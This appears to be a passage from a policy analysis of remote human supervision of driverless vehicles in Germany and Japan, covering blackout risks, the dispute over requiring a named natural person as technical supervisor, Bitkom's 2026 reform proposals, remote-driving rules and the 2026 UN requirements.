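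Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of confirmation requests its cars send to staff. It had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It can now mark a part of the city as having a power cut, and with that information the cars are less likely to send a request. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. This makes more sense than employing enough people for the worst day of the year, but it leaves more decisions to the software in unusual conditions.

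A German operator might not be able to make such a change so quickly. Once an autonomous vehicle has its operating permit, the KBA must approve changes to it before they are used. Bitkom warns that vehicles could be out of service for long periods if this applies to every software update. A keeper also cannot do without the supervisor's release where the law requires one.

### When the network fails

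A power cut can also disable the mobile network, as the San Francisco outage did in places. Supervisors then cannot reach the vehicles at all, which is a bigger problem than a longer queue. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire.

Because both countries' rules treat a lost connection as a reason to stop, a network failure could halt a whole fleet. Although stopping is sensible for a single vehicle with a broken antenna, 30 vehicles stopping within a minute of one another could block many streets just when ambulances need them. In Japan, where the supervisor has to give the command to stop, buses that the supervisor can't reach may instead keep driving with nobody able to monitor them remotely.

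In a mass failure, the number of people who can reach the vehicles matters more than the number in the control room. If a crew needs 20 minutes to drive to a shuttle and move it, three crews need more than three hours for 30 shuttles. German law requires an obstructing vehicle to be removed from the road without delay. Bitkom considers this too strict and wants operators to be able to park a broken-down vehicle safely at the roadside, as with an ordinary car. This would save time if the shuttles could get to the roadside.

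Firefighters and police officers may also need to reach the supervisor or move a shuttle themselves. Bitkom notes that the German ordinance has no specific rules on how they should communicate with the vehicle or its supervisor, and suggests California's rules as a model. A telephone number on the side of the shuttle would be little use if the network is down or 30 callers are trying to reach the same person, so emergency workers would need to know in advance how to switch off and move the vehicle without help.

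An operator can prepare for some of the effects of a blackout before it applies for approval. It could use two mobile networks with separate power supplies and agree with other companies to share recovery crews. It could also plan to take vehicles off the road as soon as the first part of the city loses power, while supervisors can still reach them. A German authority could require such a plan as a condition of the operating area's approval, and a Japanese commission could ask for it in the operation plan. Both would then have to consider the fleet as a whole, because a staffing level that is comfortable on a normal day may not be enough in a blackout.

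## 2021 to 2026: the dispute over requiring a named person

German law requires the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle to be an individual human, whose papers the vehicle's keeper must send to the authorities. A bus company can own and insure a driverless shuttle and employ everyone in the control room, but it cannot be the technical supervisor. Lawyers and companies have questioned this rule since 2021. Most critics accept that people should work in the control room, but they question whether the law should give the role to one of those people rather than to the company that employs them.

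### Why Germany wanted a natural person

The German government's main argument was that, on its reading of the 2018 UN resolution, treaty compliance required a person who could switch the vehicle off. This is a reason to require a human, but not a named one, since any company employee could do that.

The government excluded companies because it feared that their internal organisation would interfere with the duties. Suppose a shuttle reports a fault at night. If the duty belongs to a company, the night clerk and the technical department may each assume that the other is dealing with the fault. This is less likely if the duty belongs to one person. However, the company still controls the rota, the screens and the number of vehicles, so its organisation can also interfere with a named supervisor's work.

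A second reason is to keep a human in authority over the machine. If a shuttle can pass a parked lorry only by crossing a solid line, a human decides whether it may cross, and can later explain and answer for the decision. The supervisor can always stop the vehicle, but this authority is limited because they cannot always make it proceed.

The supervisor also gives passengers and rescue services someone to reach in an emergency. This is a good reason to staff the control room at all hours, but a weaker one for requiring a named individual. A fire officer who calls at three in the morning needs whoever is on duty, regardless of whose degree is on file with the authority.

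### Doubts about the treaty argument

In *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, the Berlin legal scholars Kleemann and Arzt (2021) examined the new act soon after it came into force and called the supervisor surprising at first sight. Until then, the German debate had been about levels of automation, liability and moral dilemmas, and had treated remote operators as a side issue.

Kleemann and Arzt compared the government's reading of the UN resolution with the text and found no clear statement that a person may switch the system off from any distance. The closest recommendation is that automated driving systems should "enable their deactivation in a safe manner". The recommendations on human behaviour address "users" of the system, which Kleemann and Arzt take to mean people in the vehicle rather than a remote supervisor. They concluded that the government had possibly gone further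 than the resolution, which in their view still assumed a person on board.

If they are right, appointing a natural person did not solve the treaty problem in 2021, because that person was in a control room, which was the wrong place. Appointing a company to supervise from the same room would have been no worse under the treaty.

Kleemann and Arzt pointed to a planned Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention, under which a vehicle meets the requirement to have a driver if it uses an automated system that complies with national technical and operating rules. The article took effect in July 2022, and the German act did not rely on it. Article 34bis gives Germany a firmer basis for driverless vehicles than a non-binding resolution, and it doesn't mention a natural person outside the vehicle. Germany may keep the supervisor as one of its national operating rules, but it can hardly argue any longer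 that the convention requires one.

Kleemann and Arzt thought that international agreement could make the post obsolete, or that the post could prove successful and become a model for other countries. They considered the second outcome quite possible because many technical and practical obstacles remained before vehicles could operate without human supervision.

### Duties without clear limits

The two scholars also found some of the supervisor's duties hard to define precisely, such as the duty to be ready at all times without watching constantly. Lawyers had already struggled with a similar idea in the 2017 law on drivers who look away from the road.

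A supervisor might reasonably ask whether being "ready" allows them to go to the toilet, or to eat lunch in the next room with a loud alarm set. A natural person who guesses wrong may be accused of negligence, whereas a company holding the role would treat this as a matter of scheduling staff.

Kleemann and Arzt raised several practical questions as well:

- Is it realistic for a vehicle to stop at every obstacle that it could pass only by breaking a rule, propose a manoeuvre, wait for a human and then check the manoeuvre again?
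- When must the supervisor contact the authorities, which ones, and what data may the supervisor pass on? Do these duties go beyond eCall, the emergency call that cars in the EU make automatically after a serious crash?
- Who puts out the warning triangle when a vehicle breaks down with nobody on board?
- How far can a manufacturer guarantee a radio link that depends on a mobile network run by another company?

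The 2022 ordinance resolved some of the open questions, especially those about qualifications and removing a stranded vehicle, but did not define "at all times".

When a legislature leaves a duty this vague, the first supervisor who has a serious accident has to find out in court what it meant. The best defence of such open wording is that nobody had run a regular service yet. A rule that required an answer within 30 seconds, for example, might have been too strict for a village shuttle and too lax for a bus on a level crossing.

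### What the supervisor cannot decide

Ethicists had other objections. In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) compared the supervisor's role to a remote control with a kill switch. "Kill switch" is more accurate than "remote control", because a technical supervisor can stop the vehicle but cannot steer it.

Kriebitz and colleagues mainly criticized how the act handles unavoidable crashes. The act requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to put human life above property and animals. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The act doesn't define these characteristics. In their example, a vehicle must hit either a jaywalker or someone obeying the law, and it is unclear whether breaking a traffic rule counts as a personal characteristic, like age or sex. They want public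 institutions to settle this because they think companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so.

Their article contains little about what human oversight can achieve, but the example shows one of its limits. Such a crash is over in a second or two, too quickly for anyone in a control room to take part in the decision. The supervisor's authority covers slow decisions about a vehicle that is standing safely. Engineers determine the faster ones months in advance, when they design the software, and the KBA examines the result. Naming a supervisor therefore doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the most serious decisions a vehicle makes.

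Kriebitz and colleagues welcomed the act's focus on high automation because they thought hybrid systems blur the responsibilities of humans and machines. A shuttle that needs a human's permission to pass a lorry also blurs them to some extent. Kriebitz and colleagues also saw the law as a proof of concept that the legislature would later amend. More than four years after their article, the 2021 and 2022 rules on who may supervise a vehicle in regular service have not changed.

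They also asked companies to publish how safely their vehicles drive and the patterns in their accidents, but warned that too much openness can help hackers. A company could publish how long vehicles wait for an answer from the control room and how often supervisors refuse a manoeuvre. These figures would reveal little to an attacker and would help show whether human oversight is useful.

### The moral crumple zone

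The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on operators who had faced confusing instruments and automation.

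A moral crumple zone, where a human unfairly takes the blame, is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, where no human can fairly take it.

The best-known case on the road happened in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The blame had some basis, since the driver had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road. But Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one.

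A German technical supervisor has no brake pedal and is not required to watch the road. If a shuttle fails to recognise a cyclist and sends no signal, the supervisor has breached none of the four statutory duties. The supervisor's civil liability is also lighter than a driver's. On paper, German law keeps the supervisor's blame fairly well in proportion to their control over the vehicle.

The supervisor does have real control over two things, deactivating the vehicle and refusing a manoeuvre. If a supervisor ignores a clear signal to deactivate, or releases a shuttle into a lane that the cameras don't show, blaming them is not a case of the moral crumple zone, because a competent supervisor would have acted differently.

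The worry is most convincing for releases that look routine. A supervisor of ten vehicles that each request help every two hours handles about 40 requests in an eight-hour shift and almost 9,000 in a year. Nearly all of them will end well, so the supervisor comes to trust the vehicles' proposals and begins to approve them quickly. If one release ends in a crash, a court will have plenty of time to examine it and will know how it ended.

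The evidence may also disadvantage the supervisor, because a German vehicle must record the time of each release but not the camera images the supervisor relied on. Bitkom proposes that vehicles briefly record safety-relevant events when an accident happens, since there is no longer a driver to act as a witness. If the recording included the supervisor's screen, it could show whether the supervisor had been careful and so help to clear or convict them.

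The manufacturer and the vehicle's keeper control most of what makes a supervisor likely to make a mistake. The manufacturer decides how the request looks and whether "approve" is the largest button on the screen. The keeper decides how many vehicles each supervisor has and whether to complain when answers take too long. A fair investigation would examine these choices before judging the supervisor, but that takes more work than checking when the supervisor gave approval.

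Giving the role to a company would only partly reduce the problem. A person would still press the button, and German criminal law applies only to natural persons, even if a company holds the post. The main benefit would be that investigators would no longer start with one person whom the law calls the supervisor.

Being the named supervisor can also help an employee. An engineer with a personal legal duty to assess each manoeuvre has a good reason to resist a manager who wants faster releases. This only helps if the engineer can risk losing the job, because section 14 of the ordinance gives supervisors no special protection against dismissal.

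### Japan made the operator answerable

Japan also requires a human supervisor, but the main sanction, loss of the permit, falls on the operator. The operator chooses the vehicles, pays the staff and writes the operation plan, so the sanction applies to the party that can fix a problem. This is probably the strongest argument for the Japanese approach.

The objection is that an operator can lose its permit without anyone inside the company feeling responsible. Japan partly addresses this by also barring the company's officers from a new permit for five years. Supervisors have no such personal stake in the permit, but they also have fewer grounds of their own for resisting a bad instruction.

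Japan settled this question without much discussion of who counts as the driver of a driverless vehicle. The Road Traffic Act excludes specified automated operation from its legal definition of "driving". By 2023, the Japanese debate was more about which services the permit should cover, such as truck convoys on motorways and privately owned cars.

Those two cases make the neglected question harder to avoid. In a convoy, a human might drive the first truck while the others follow with nobody on board. That person could count as the driver of the first truck only, as the driver of all of them, or as the supervisor of the rest. With a private car, there may be no company to hold a permit or be harmed by losing it. Leaving the question open has caused few problems while every service has had a professional operator, but it will matter more if Japan extends the system.

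### Bitkom's proposal to let a company hold the post

In February 2026, Bitkom, which represents more than 2,300 companies in the digital economy, proposed changing both the German act and the ordinance so that a company or other legal person could be the technical supervisor. Individuals would still do the work on its behalf, in clearly assigned roles, and a keeper could still appoint an individual as supervisor. The proposal is modelled on the British "no-user-in-charge operator", a company responsible for vehicles in which nobody on board has to be ready to drive.

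Bitkom argues that section 14 of the ordinance assigns quite different tasks to one person. It cites industry standards that divide remote assistance into dealing with the vehicle and dealing with people. One person might not be good at both, so a company could hire a technician to read fault messages and a former tram conductor to calm frightened passengers.

A company can already divide the work between a qualified supervisor and assistants, but it cannot hold the legal duties itself or transfer them to a specialist firm. Under Bitkom's proposal, a firm running a control centre for five towns could take on the supervisor's role itself instead of providing each town with named individuals.

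Both sides say they want to stop responsibility from getting lost. In 2021 the government feared this would happen inside a company. Bitkom, in its comments on passenger transport law, wants the fleet operator to carry the main responsibility for operations because the operator controls monitoring, interventions and maintenance. It argues that this would keep responsibility from being spread too thinly across the parties involved. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether responsibility is more likely to get lost among a company's departments or between the company and an individual employee.

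Bitkom's members would benefit from cheaper and more flexible staffing, which is a reason to examine its proposal closely. The proposal would be easier to accept if the company had to record who was on duty and who answered each request. The Japanese police already require such a record in some cases. With one, a German court could still identify the person who answered a request, and the authority would deal with the company that had trained and equipped them.

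German railways offer another possible compromise. Railway companies appoint an operations manager (*Eisenbahnbetriebsleiter*), who must be reliable and must normally pass a special examination. The rules also provide for deputies, and the supervisory authority can relax some requirements where operations are simple. A similar rule for driverless vehicles could make the company responsible for supervision while keeping one qualified person whom the authority knows by name. It could also specify who stands in for that person at night, which the present ordinance doesn't do.

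### Complaints about degrees and about testing

Bitkom calls the qualifications required of the supervisor irrelevant to the job. It argues that a general academic degree doesn't prove someone can work safely with a particular driving system, and that the requirement keeps out capable people without making the service measurably safer.

Requiring a degree has one clear advantage, which is that authorities can check a certificate in a minute, whereas judging somebody's skill in a control room is much harder. But a 1995 degree in aerospace engineering satisfies the ordinance, and it is little evidence that its holder can judge a gap in traffic from a camera picture. A practical test like the one assistants take every year would measure such skills better.

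Bitkom also objects to the requirement for a supervisor on site during tests. It proposes two steps:

1. Operators could test without anyone on board or nearby once the vehicle has its operating permit, while they wait for approval of the operating area.
2. Later, a testing permit alone would be enough for driverless tests with a limited group of passengers.

It argues that passengers behave differently when no staff are in the vehicle, so an operator cannot learn how to handle unaccompanied passengers while staff are present. This is convincing for passengers who panic or refuse to get out. It is less convincing as a reason to remove staff from an unproven vehicle, since a driving software error could injure somebody who never agreed to take part. The first step is safer in this respect because the KBA would already have approved the vehicle.

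### What politicians changed in 2026

Germany's governing coalition promised to make the country a lead market for autonomous driving. Green members of parliament asked the government about its plans for model regions, and it answered in February in *Modellregionen autonomes und vernetztes Fahren* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

On 20 November 2026, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, passed a resolution proposed by Lower Saxony and Saarland. It called for larger model regions, including some that cross state borders, and for funding aimed more at regular service. In the statement *Rückenwind aus Niedersachsen*, Lange, a member of the European Parliament, linked the initiative to a call for Europe to get autonomous vehicles onto the road.

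A resolution of this kind does not change the law, and the demands Kellerhoff reports do not include a change to the supervisor. Larger regions could still affect the job, because a control room that serves a whole region can share its supervisors among more vehicles. However, crews must drive further to collect stranded shuttles.

The federal government could have changed the supervision rules when it presented two packages for cutting transport bureaucracy on 14 August 2026. But the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026) proposes only two changes to the Road Traffic Act. One concerns online vehicle registration, and the other clarifies when keepers must check the driving licence of anyone who will drive their vehicle. They would normally check it before the first drive, and again only if they had reason to doubt that the person was still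 allowed to drive. A technical supervisor does not drive, so this could matter only when staff move a broken-down shuttle manually.

The second package, the Bundesregierung's *Verordnung zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), would amend 17 ordinances on subjects from taxis to air traffic control, but not the ordinance on autonomous vehicles.

To relieve the shortage of drivers, the package would abolish the nationwide test of professional knowledge for people who drive taxis, hire cars and shared on-demand services, though each state could still require one. If it takes effect as proposed, taxi drivers in states that don't require a test could work without passing one, while the technical supervisor of a driverless taxi would still need a technical degree or a technician's certificate.

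The rules for taxi drivers and supervisors could reasonably differ, because a taxi driver is responsible for one car and has passed a driving test, whereas one supervisor may be responsible for dozens of vehicles. But the government relaxed the taxi rules because of a shortage of skilled staff, and control rooms could face the same shortage.

### Why remote driving got its own ordinance

Germany issued a separate ordinance on remote driving in July 2025. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport had given its reasons in the November 2024 draft, *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024). Technical hurdles had kept companies from making full use of the rules for autonomous vehicles, and the ministry hoped remote driving would help them reach regular service. For example, when an autonomous shuttle reaches the edge of its operating area, a remote driver could take over and continue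 the journey. Remote drivers could also bring shared cars to customers.

The existing ordinance could not cover remote driving because it assumes that the vehicle drives itself. A remote driver controls the vehicle from a stationary control station with a steering wheel and pedals, so the draft treats them as the driver under the Road Traffic Act. They count as the driver whenever they are steering the vehicle or are required to steer it. Someone who was looking at a phone when they should have taken control would therefore still have the driver's duties.

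| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver under the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The vehicle | The person at the control station |
| Attention | Ready to respond, but need not watch constantly | Equipment checks throughout that the driver is present and attentive |
| Alcohol | No automatic test in the ordinance | Automatic breath test before the journey |
| Driving licence | Valid for the class of vehicle | Held for that class for at least three years in a row |
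| Technical degree or certificate | Required | Not among the papers for the application |
| Place of work | Not specified | In Germany |
| Name in the vehicle's data | No | Yes |

The draft identifies remote drivers much more closely than the Level 4 rules identify supervisors. The vehicle's keeper must name the drivers in the application and prove that it employs them. Drivers log in with a personal key, and the vehicle's data include the name on their certificate. The equipment warns a driver who stops paying attention, and the vehicle stops itself if the driver doesn't react.

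These rules suit remote driving because a remote driver controls the vehicle from moment to moment, so an investigator can use the name in the data to identify who was steering. In a Level 4 vehicle, the software drives, and the investigator could often use the supervisor's name to identify only who was on duty remotely when the software made a mistake.

The ministry planned the ordinance as a five-year trial that could be extended once for another five years. Each keeper must take part in an independent research project that also studies the effects on remote drivers, and must deliver a final report after three years. The research could provide useful evidence for control rooms in general, for example on how long people can concentrate on video images.

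An operator that wants remote drivers to assist its technical supervisors would probably need approval under both ordinances. Its staff would always need to know which job they were doing, because they are legally drivers only while driving remotely.

### The UN rules of 2026

The UN safety requirements for automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, cover vehicles and their manufacturers. Each country decides who must be on duty outside the vehicle, what training that person needs and whether a company may hold the post. Both countries can therefore apply the UN requirements while Germany continues to require a natural person and Japan a permit holder.

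The UN rules may still influence the German debate indirectly. Bitkom points out that the UN approach asks whether a vehicle is free of unreasonable risks, while the German ordinance requires that it neither impair road safety nor endanger anyone's life or health, which no vehicle can achieve if the wording is taken literally. Bitkom wants Germany to adopt the UN wording. An authority that applied the UN standard might also ask how much risk each control-room requirement removes. Requirements for a working alarm and a crew that arrives quickly would probably be easier to justify on that basis than the requirement for an engineering degree.

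Common vehicle rules would also make national differences in staffing more noticeable. A manufacturer could eventually sell much the same shuttle in Munich and Tokyo, but only the operator in Munich would need an engineer or technician to supervise it.
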